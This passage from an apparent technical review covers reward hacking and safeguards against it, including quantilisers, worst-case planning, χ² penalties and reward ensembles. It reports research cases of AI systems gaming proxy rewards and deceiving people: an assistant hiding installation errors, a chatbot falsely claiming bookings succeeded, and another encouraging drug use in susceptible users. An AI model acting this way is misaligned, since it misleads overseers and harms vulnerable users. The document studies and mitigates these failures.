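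HedgeTune needs both the proxy reward and the true reward for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues say a small sample is enough and that developers need to calibrate only once. The true rewards can come from an answer key, or from a better judge that is too expensive to use all the time. If that judge makes systematic errors, they will affect the tuned setting.

The sample also has to include answers that best-of-n sampling would select. With n = 1,000, it picks from roughly the top thousandth of the proxy's ranking, and a few hundred random answers would probably include none of those. Developers can instead generate many answers, which is easy, and collect true rewards only for the ones that different values of n would select.

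In one test, the researchers took 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking among the best ones. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, a well-tuned soft best-of-n did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. This shows that tuning works when the proxy fails in a known way, but the researchers built in the failure themselves.

A second test used proxies with 44 million parameters, which the researchers trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model. In some versions, they made a quarter of the labels wrong. Reward hacking was more pronounced with wrong labels and with fewer comparisons. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, a well-chosen setting reached the peak. With some proxies, the gold reward fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1, which means ignoring the proxy. In a few runs, the gold reward fell or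 stayed flat before rising.

Khalaf and colleagues also report that tuning reduced reward hacking on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult questions with known answers, even with a proxy of 8 billion parameters. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) similarly uses a small set of reliably scored answers to decide how much weight to give each of several language models and reward models. The combined system kept improving as it sampled more answers, and it did better than best-of-n sampling.

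### How much optimisation the feedback can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not describe the effect with a clean formula. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model.

In their model, the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each question makes only some answers relevant, and any given answer is relevant with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, collected without knowing which question will come up. The policy may use them to pick a relevant answer, but its average KL divergence from a reference policy that ignores rewards must not exceed K. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain over the reference policy is at most

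σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first half of the proof bounds the gain in average reward by the KL divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy chooses without any information about the rewards, so the reward of its answer is a draw from a normal distribution. To do better on average, a policy has to make high-reward answers more common, which increases the divergence. Shifting the whole distribution upwards achieves a given gain with the least divergence. A shift of g standard deviations produces a divergence of g²/2 nats, so a policy with a divergence of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), and doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

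The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM will be relevant to the question. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than if it knew which of the roughly 2pM relevant answers was best. The highest of N normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log N), which gives the limit once we add 1 to N to allow for a fallback. This argument depends only on which answers appear in the comparisons, so it holds even if the labels contain mistakes.

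Suppose p is 0.01 and the developer has 300,000 comparisons. Then 2pM is 6,000, and the data limit is σ√(2 log 6,001), or about 4.2σ. With 3 million comparisons it is about 4.7σ. Ten times as much feedback raises the person's maximum possible gain by about 12%.

The real gain may be much smaller than the limit. Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair within a fixed set of answers guarantees some gain. With 300,000 comparisons, the set can contain 774 answers, about 8 of them relevant to any one question. The best of 8 normal draws averages only 1.4σ, a third of the limit. The two figures get closer as the data grow, and for extremely large datasets they differ by a factor of at most about 1.4.

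The formula sets an upper limit on the gain in true reward but doesn't predict a fall. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the comparisons cannot support further improvement, though the true reward could stay level. Whether it falls depends on the proxy's errors, which the limit does not account for.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of training data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons for each question. They then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new questions, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

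The theory predicts that this peak rises linearly with √log M. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the researchers compared four possible relationships. R² is the share of the variation in the peaks that each one explains.

| Peak gold reward grows in line with | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

R² for √log M ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across all ten combinations of proxy size, labelling noise and optimisation method. In the noisy runs, about a third of the labels differed from the error-free ones. Some runs replaced best-of-n sampling with the calculated result of ideal training under a KL penalty.

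These results are strong evidence that the gains from more feedback shrink quickly, but they support √log M in particular less strongly. Over this range of data, √log M is hard to distinguish from log M, which fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Statistical tests did favour √log M for the larger proxies with error-free labels.

The fit doesn't confirm the explanation behind the formula either. The test questions were new and their answers freshly generated, so the proxies had almost certainly not been trained on those answers. Taken literally, the theory would predict no gain, because it treats every answer without a comparison as a random draw. The proxies succeeded because neural networks generalise from one answer to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of this generalisation, but nobody has measured it independently. They leave tests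 with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

### Choosing how far to optimise

A developer can't use the formula to choose n, since p is unknown, but it does suggest how n should change as feedback accumulates. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises log(2pM) by 2.3, whatever p is. For best-of-n sampling, whose KL divergence is close to log n − 1 when n is large, raising the divergence by 2.3 nats means sampling about ten times as many answers. On this theory, n should grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. The guaranteed gain supports slower growth, in proportion to the square root of that number, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about three times as many answers.

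The point at which true performance starts to fall has to be measured. A developer can generate many answers to each of a set of test questions, find the ones the proxy would pick from n = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 answers, and ask people to judge them without seeing the proxy's scores. Testing several widely spaced values of n is safer than stopping at the first decline, because performance may rise again. The judgements should also be separate from those used to train the proxy, because reusing those would tend to make the proxy look better than it is.

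If several settings look about equally good in the results, there is a case for choosing one at the lower end of the range. Under Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak gives three quarters of the maximum gain. In the earlier example with made-up coefficients, that means sampling about 6 answers instead of 150. Going the same distance in d beyond the peak also gives three quarters of the maximum gain, but requires about 22,000 answers.

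A measured peak in true performance applies only to the combination of proxy, policy and search method that produced it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach its peak, so a divergence limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other. A more capable policy also needs new measurements, because Pan and co-workers observed sudden drops in true performance as capability increased.

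## Behaviour that changes what the person sees or wants

A robot that learns from a person's judgements can get a higher inferred reward by doing what the person wants, but it may also get one by changing what the person sees or their preferences. If it changes either one, the evidence about the true reward depends on the robot's chosen behaviour.

### Judging by appearances

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered in front of it, which from the camera's viewpoint looked like a successful grasp. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

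People chose clips in which the robot's hand seemed to hold the object, and training made that behaviour more common. The robot didn't need to plan to deceive anyone for this to happen. The learned reward may have predicted people's judgements perfectly, and collecting more judgements from the same camera angle would have repeated the mistake.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this problem. The person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges each behaviour by its average reward under that belief. A system that ignores this learns how good behaviour looks. For any policy,

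apparent reward = true reward + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Suppose the policy that looks best to the person is not truly best. Compared with the truly best policy, it has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward, so the person must either overestimate its reward more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation (making results look better than they are) and the second overjustification (giving up true reward to make a good impression). They prove that at least one must occur in this case if what happened completely determines what the person sees.

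One of their examples is an assistant that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point. It can then try to install a second package, which is worth 10 points if it works and −5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure is worth −6 to the person instead of −5. The person sees only a log. If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. A person who considers these equally likely values that log at −2. The table assumes that the second installation works half the time.

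| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True reward | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries the second package and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second package and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on this person's judgements produces an assistant that hides errors, because a visible failure totals −4 while a hidden one looks like −2 to them. The person still thinks there is an even chance that the assistant stopped, but it never does. Their belief would be harmless if it matched the assistant's behaviour.

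More suspicion helps up to a point. The assistant no longer gains by hiding errors once the person believes the probability that such a log hides a failure is above 5/6. But suppose the person puts that probability at 90%, and the second installation has only a 10% chance of working. Stopping is then the best policy, with a true reward of 1, but its apparent reward is −4.4. Trying openly has a true and apparent reward of −2.5, which is the highest apparent reward of the three policies. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the person will be able to see from the log that it hid nothing.

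Lang and colleagues confirmed both results by training policies in this small simulated world. They then gave the learning system a description of what the person could see and would believe, which led to the best policy in three of four test cases, but not in the one in the table. In that case, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide an error, so the person's choices cannot show how much they value each kind of success separately. Outside a small example, an engineer would also struggle to specify what a person would believe after reading each possible log. Having people make some judgements with full information may be more practical.

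### Earlier, present and later preferences

Even a person who sees everything may judge the same behaviour differently later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) allows for this by adding the person's cognitive state θ to the usual model of a robot's task. This state includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the robot's actions can change it. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. A trajectory's total reward is the sum of R(s, a; θ) over its steps, and someone has to choose which θ to use at each step.

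In the main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. Suppose there are five steps and leaving Bob alone is worth 0. If each step is scored by his preferences at the time, exposing him at every step earns −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, so the system does it. If his final preferences are used for every step, exposure earns 500. If his initial preferences are used, it earns −500, so the system leaves him alone.

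Optimising for a person's initial preferences can trap them. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and draw him back if he lost interest. It can also lead to changes the person later regrets. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet, and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

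Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose which preferences count.

| Preferences that count | What this permits or rules out |
|---|---|
| Present ones, at each step | Permits changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final ones | Permits any influence that the person approves of afterwards |
| Initial ones | Permits keeping people as they are, or pushing them towards a goal they will regret |
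| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for improving on that course, and still permits some harmful influence |
| Present ones, if they develop as they would have without the system | Rules out all influence, including teaching |
| Present ones, looking only one step ahead | Permits quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Depends on who chooses, and can still push people away from that set |
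| Every set the person could come to have | Permits only what all of them rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing |

Planning less far ahead is only a partial remedy, as the sixth row shows. It prevents influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, so a system that planned one step ahead would leave Bob alone. But clickbait is rewarded immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead takes account of the trust that clickbait destroys.

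Carroll and colleagues proposed the last rule themselves. It protects every version of Bob, but the two versions disagree so completely that the system can do nothing for him. These examples show that each rule can fail even if the system knows exactly what the person wants now and would want later, so better reward inference alone would not solve the problem. The examples are too small to show how often real systems would cause such harm.

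### Language models trained on user feedback

Experiments with language models show that training can find these strategies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model already trained to behave safely. They trained it further, in repeated rounds, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

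In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool, and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, much like Lang and colleagues' assistant. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drug use or violence, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them.

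In practice, not all users would reward such encouragement, so the researchers varied the share who did. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions contained clues, such as a tendency to depend on the chatbot, and the effect occurred even without an explicit statement that a user was gullible.

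A calculation shows why so few are enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement gains 1 point of feedback from each of them but loses 1 from anyone else. A model that encourages everyone loses 0.96 points per user on average. If the model can tell users apart, it can encourage only the susceptible ones and gain 1 point from each without losing any from the rest, so the majority's good judgement doesn't protect the minority.

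Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of training often helped more. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

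The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't show how many real people would do so. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that, in real conversations, users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings to those its researchers had flagged as potentially disempowering than to conversations overall. This suggests that training on those ratings could reward the wrong behaviour, though it doesn't show that anyone was harmed or that a developer trained on them.

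### When the model cannot tell users apart

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when users' wishes are hidden. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were at fault, using the Reddit community's verdict as the correct answer.

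The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault. That rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among the training users. Across the runs with about 25% or 50% validation-seekers, it rose almost as much for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points). After training, the model still distinguished at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but it sided with both groups more often.

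When users stated their goals during training, the model behaved more like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiments. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most other users. Hiding information about users therefore spreads the harm instead of removing it. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) also found that a model's rate of deception rose from about 27% to 31% when just 10% of the users behind its training data were biased.

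Larger models are not consistently safer. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three settings adapted from Williams and colleagues, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users. Larger models singled out susceptible users for harmful treatment less in the therapy setting, but more when giving general advice or discussing politics. The models were old and had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to today's leading models.

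### Teaching and manipulation

A ban on all influence would be too strict, because people go to tutors and therapists partly to change. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They object that a system following Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule would often do nothing.

We can't tell good influence from bad by the numbers in a reward function. Suppose Bob hates his first piano lesson, scoring it at −100, but grows to love playing and scores later lessons at +100. The numbers are the same as in the conspiracy example, yet most of us would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

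One possible test is whether the person approves of the change afterwards. Kanwal and Tran use a version of this test, which they call reflective endorsement and judge by the preferences the person ends up with. Bob's conversion would pass this test because the converted Bob is glad of it, so they also include other requirements, such as limits on manipulation.

A more promising test is how the change came about. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities or conceals its purpose, and so undermines a person's ability to choose for themselves. Changing someone's mind with good reasons does not count. By this definition, the therapy chatbot exploited its users' dependence, and the booking assistant hid its reason for talking about the weather. A piano teacher, by contrast, can explain the purpose of every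 exercise and still teach effectively. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that we need to understand what caused changes in people's moral judgements to decide which ones an AI system should follow.

Building this test into training is difficult. Thumbs-up ratings don't record why a person was pleased, and the filter in the booking experiment caught open lies but missed subtle steering. Carroll and colleagues suggest using reward functions that score changes in preferences directly, so that a person could object to becoming a conspiracy theorist even if they would enjoy being one.

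Some conflicts would remain even without manipulation. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A ban on manipulation would stop the assistant from soothing her health worries just to make her easier to satisfy, but the assistant would still have to choose which of her two requests to follow.

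## Choosing behaviour more cautiously

If a robot's posterior is right, the robot does best on average by choosing the behaviour with the highest average reward. Engineers can rarely be sure of this, so researchers have proposed rules that accept a lower average in exchange for some protection against errors. A robot can plan for the worst reward it considers plausible, choose at random among behaviours that score well, stay close to a reference policy, or penalise behaviours whose scores are uncertain.

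### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A worst-case robot scores each behaviour under every plausible reward, notes the lowest score, and picks the behaviour whose lowest score is highest. Suppose the cup-carrying robot has seen the person choose route B over route A and still considers all six sets of weights plausible.

| Route | Speed, steadiness, laptop | Lowest reward | Average reward |
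|---|---|---|---|
| C | (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 6.0 |
| D | (2, 2, 0) | 4 | 6.9 |
| E | (5, 2, 1) | −3 | 9.9 |

The robot picks C. If the true weights are (1, 3, −10), C is worth 6 and the best route, D, is worth 8, so the regret is 2. Plain maximisation picks E, which has a regret of 7. But if the person likes having coffee carried over the laptop and the true weights are (1, 3, +10), E is worth 21 and C has a regret of 15. Averaged over the posterior, C is worth 3.9 points less than E.

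This rule protects the person only if the plausible rewards include one that penalises the harmful behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed inverse reward design to infer a suitable range of rewards from the one an engineer has written. In their example, Alice's reward covers dirt and grass but has no term for lava. The robot assumes that she probably wrote a reward that works well in the environment where she tested it:

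P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

Here w is a candidate for the true weights, and φ̃ lists the average feature totals that the written reward leads to in the training environment. Their product w · φ̃ is the true reward of that behaviour if w is correct, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written.

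The training environment has no lava, so the lava total is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The lava weight therefore cancels out of the calculation, and its posterior is the same as its prior. The grass total depends on what she writes, so her reward is evidence about the grass weight.

Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a sample of those rewards or treat the written reward as though Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training.

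"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid world. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. In one version, each terrain type had its own feature. In another, two sensors agreed in training, but in the test one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In these simple versions, a robot that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably avoided the problems that affected a robot taking the written reward literally.

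A harder version gave the robot 50 numbers describing each square and no feature for lava. The method still worked well when the written reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label a lava square as the target.

The robot can look for the worst reward for a whole trajectory or for each step separately. The second option is more cautious, since the robot can assume a different reward at every step, and it was also more reliable in the experiment. The robot considered only a sample of rewards from the posterior. To judge a whole trajectory, it needed a single sampled reward that gave a suitably low value to every type of terrain. When it judged each step separately, a different sampled reward could provide the low value for each type.

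### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Adding a constant to each candidate reward function does not change the choice of a robot that maximises the average reward, but it can change the choice of a robot that maximises the worst-case reward if the constant differs between candidates. The calculation for the three routes set each reward to zero where all the features are zero. Suppose the robot instead subtracts the reward of a reference route from the reward of each route. The table shows the lowest value of that difference across the six sets of weights.

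| Reference route | C | D | E | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | −2 | −9 | C |
| D | −2 | 0 | −7 | D |
| E | −15 | −13 | 0 | E |

In each case the robot picks the reference route, even when that route passes over the laptop. The reference route always scores zero against itself, so another route can beat it only if it is better under every plausible reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points for measuring rewards. If the robot measures rewards from its starting state, it tends to stay put when it is very unsure. It can also measure them against the average features of its behaviour in training, or compare each trajectory with all the others available. Using the training features worked best in their grid world, probably because most test maps still allowed a route much like those in training. The researchers expect the best choice to depend on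 the situation.

They also point out that a worst-case robot avoids unforeseen good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as lava. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, calls this "blindness to success". One of the rules he tested subtracts a multiple of the reward's variance from its average, so a small risk can be worth taking. With a multiple of 0.1, the cup-carrying robot scores C at 6.0, D at 6.6 and E at 2.9, and picks D. With 0.01 it would pick E, and with 1 it would pick C. The engineer has to choose the multiple, and the rule still penalises E for the chance that the person would love it.

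### Quantilisers

A quantiliser chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction q of what a reference policy would do. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. With q = 0.1 and a reference policy that imitates people, the robot chooses from the top tenth of what a person would do, as scored by the proxy reward.

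Suppose one in fifty of the arm's ordinary routes is like E, and the rest are split equally between routes like C and routes like D. The top 10% by average reward then contains all of the E routes and some of the D routes, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks E 20% of the time and D 80%. For a person with weights of (1, 3, −10), this is worth 6.6 on average, compared with 1 for plain maximisation and 6 for the worst-case rule.

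The guarantee follows from a limit on how much more common any behaviour can become. Let p(a) be the probability that the reference policy produces behaviour a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser does. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. No behaviour therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

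Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Let h(a) be the harm from behaviour a that the proxy reward leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all behaviours gives

average harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the reference policy.

If carrying coffee over the laptop does 10 points of harm, the reference policy does 0.2 points on average. The quantiliser can do at most 2 points on average, and in this example it does exactly 2.

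Best-of-n sampling has the same limit when n = 1/q, because a behaviour is at most n times as likely to appear among n samples as in one. But the quantiliser gets a higher proxy reward. With q = 0.1, its choice is on average at the 95th percentile of the reference policy, compared with about the 91st for best-of-10. Taylor proved that no rule with the same limit does better, since the quantiliser gives the highest-scoring behaviours as much probability as the limit allows.

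A smaller q raises both the proxy reward and the possible harm. The table assumes that the reference policy's proxy rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that its hidden harm averages 0.2.

| q | Average proxy reward | Most hidden harm possible on average | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the reference policy) | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
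| 0.1 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.02 | 9.9 | 10.0 | −0.1 |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.2, but finding that value requires an estimate of the reference policy's hidden harm.

Adding a bonus for ordinary behaviour to the proxy reward and then choosing the highest-scoring behaviour does not give this protection. If a million behaviours are equally common, always picking one of them makes it a million times as likely as before, and that one behaviour might account for all the hidden harm. The online post *when to use quantilization* makes this point against several ways of mixing imitation with optimisation.

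### When the quantiliser's guarantee fails

The proof requires that everything the proxy leaves out is harmful. If some behaviours are better than the proxy indicates, their hidden benefits can cancel out serious hidden harms in the reference policy's average. The quantiliser might then keep the harms and discard the benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that hidden benefits of up to c points add (1/q − 1)c to the possible loss. With q = 0.1 and c = 1, the limit in the table rises from 2 points to 11. If the hidden benefits have no upper limit, a quantiliser has no useful advantage. The best guarantee then comes from copying the reference policy if hidden harms are also unlimited, or from either copying or plain maximisation if hidden harms are limited.

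Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated games, training them to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. In one, a hopping robot got proxy reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained on that reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers earned more true reward than plain reinforcement learning in all three games. They clearly beat simple imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only one of the three where the guarantee should have applied. The guarantee assumes that the robot can sample exactly from the top fraction, but these agents learned an approximation from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

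More recently, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested random selection on a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*. A policy proposed 75 short action sequences at a time, and a faulty simulator scored them. The researchers compared choosing the top-scoring sequence with soft best-of-n sampling, which chooses at random but favours high scores. The table shows the best soft setting for each fault.

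| Fault in the simulator | Tasks completed safely, top score | Tasks completed safely, soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Errors in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

The policy completed 43.8% safely without selection. The gains from soft selection are modest, and no single setting was best for every fault, so an engineer who didn't know the fault would probably gain less.

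The protection quantilisers offer also weakens over many decisions. If a robot applies the rule separately to each of ten actions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the original distribution. Applying the rule once to whole policies limits the factor to 10, but requires a good way to sample policies. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a robot that picks at random among states with high observed rewards, some of which are false. If 5 out of 100 such states have false readings, the robot usually picks a good one. The guarantee is much weaker when truly rewarding states are rare.

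The reference policy matters most. If half of the arm's ordinary routes went over the laptop, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would take route E every time. A quantiliser also cannot discover new behaviours, because it only does things its reference policy might do. If the reference policy produces the best behaviour once in a billion times, a quantiliser that reliably picks it may also make some harmful behaviour a billion times as common.

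### Staying near a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy to define both reward hacking and a reasonable proxy. They count it as reward hacking when an optimised policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. They consider a proxy reasonable, and call it correlated, if its reward correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits.

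In one traffic simulator, average speed is a proxy for short commutes, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. Autonomous cars that maximised average speed without restriction blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the correlation under ordinary driving did not cover this case.

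The guarantee limits the damage according to how far the new policy moves from the states and actions the reference policy visits:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations under that policy, and ρ is the correlation. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's, averaged over what the new policy visits, minus 1. It is zero if the policies are identical.

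We can derive the guarantee by splitting the proxy reward into two parts. Measured in standard deviations, the proxy reward is ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. Changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations. The error therefore accounts for at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²) of the gain in proxy reward. The rest must come from the true reward, and dividing that remainder by ρ gives the formula.

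Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the formula allows it to fall by up to 0.25. The robot can therefore maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², with the multiple depending on ρ. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the robot may be unable to raise the proxy reward enough without moving far from the reference policy.

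Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² to KL divergence because it much more heavily penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If a policy raises a state's share of visits from 1% to 10%, the KL divergence is 0.14 nats and χ² is 0.8. If the share rises to 10% from one in a million, the KL divergence is only 1.1 nats, but χ² is about 10,000. A KL penalty can fail when a proxy has heavy-tailed errors, whereas the χ² guarantee needs only a finite variance under the reference policy.

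Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the states that the policies visit, not only the actions they take in each state. In a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can give a general guarantee. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

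The table gives the true reward in the five test environments, where higher is better. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from restrictions. The gridworld proxy rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. For the chatbot, a larger reward model served as the true reward.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
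|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than the reference policy, but adding the χ² penalty produced policies that did better than the reference in all five cases. The improvement was about 85% of that from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task, where good policies may look very different from the reference policy.

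These results are for each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A developer without that information would have to estimate ρ or try several strengths and check the results. No one can calculate χ² exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Errors in that network could weaken the protection.

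### Reward ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same behaviour. Averaging their scores can cancel some of their errors, as it did in McKinney and colleagues' grid world. A more cautious robot can use the lowest score, or subtract a measure of the models' disagreement from the average.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested these rules on language models in *Helping or Herding?*. They built 25 reward models of each size from five separately pretrained networks. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but disagreed much more about answers optimised for reward. Models that shared a pretrained network tended to share errors. The researchers then used a larger reward model to compare summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling with the original policy's summaries. Those chosen by an ensemble of five models with separate pretraining won 90%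 of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models with the same pretraining and 85.3% for a typical single model. The plain average usually did about as well as the more cautious rules.

Even the more varied ensembles had weaknesses that a policy could exploit. About 8% of the answers in one set of human comparisons contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote short summaries with few numbers, which left less room for errors. All the members of each ensemble gave higher rewards to these changes, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem.

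### When every member shares an error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each member's error into a part common to all members and a part of its own. With m members and independent parts,

variance of the average error = variance of the shared part + (variance of the individual part)/m.

Adding members reduces only the second term. Disagreement depends entirely on the individual part, so it can be low while the shared error is large. If every member's error has the same variance and any two have a correlation of c, m members reduce the variance as much as

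m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. With c = 0.5, four members are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than 2. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models were worth about 1.5.

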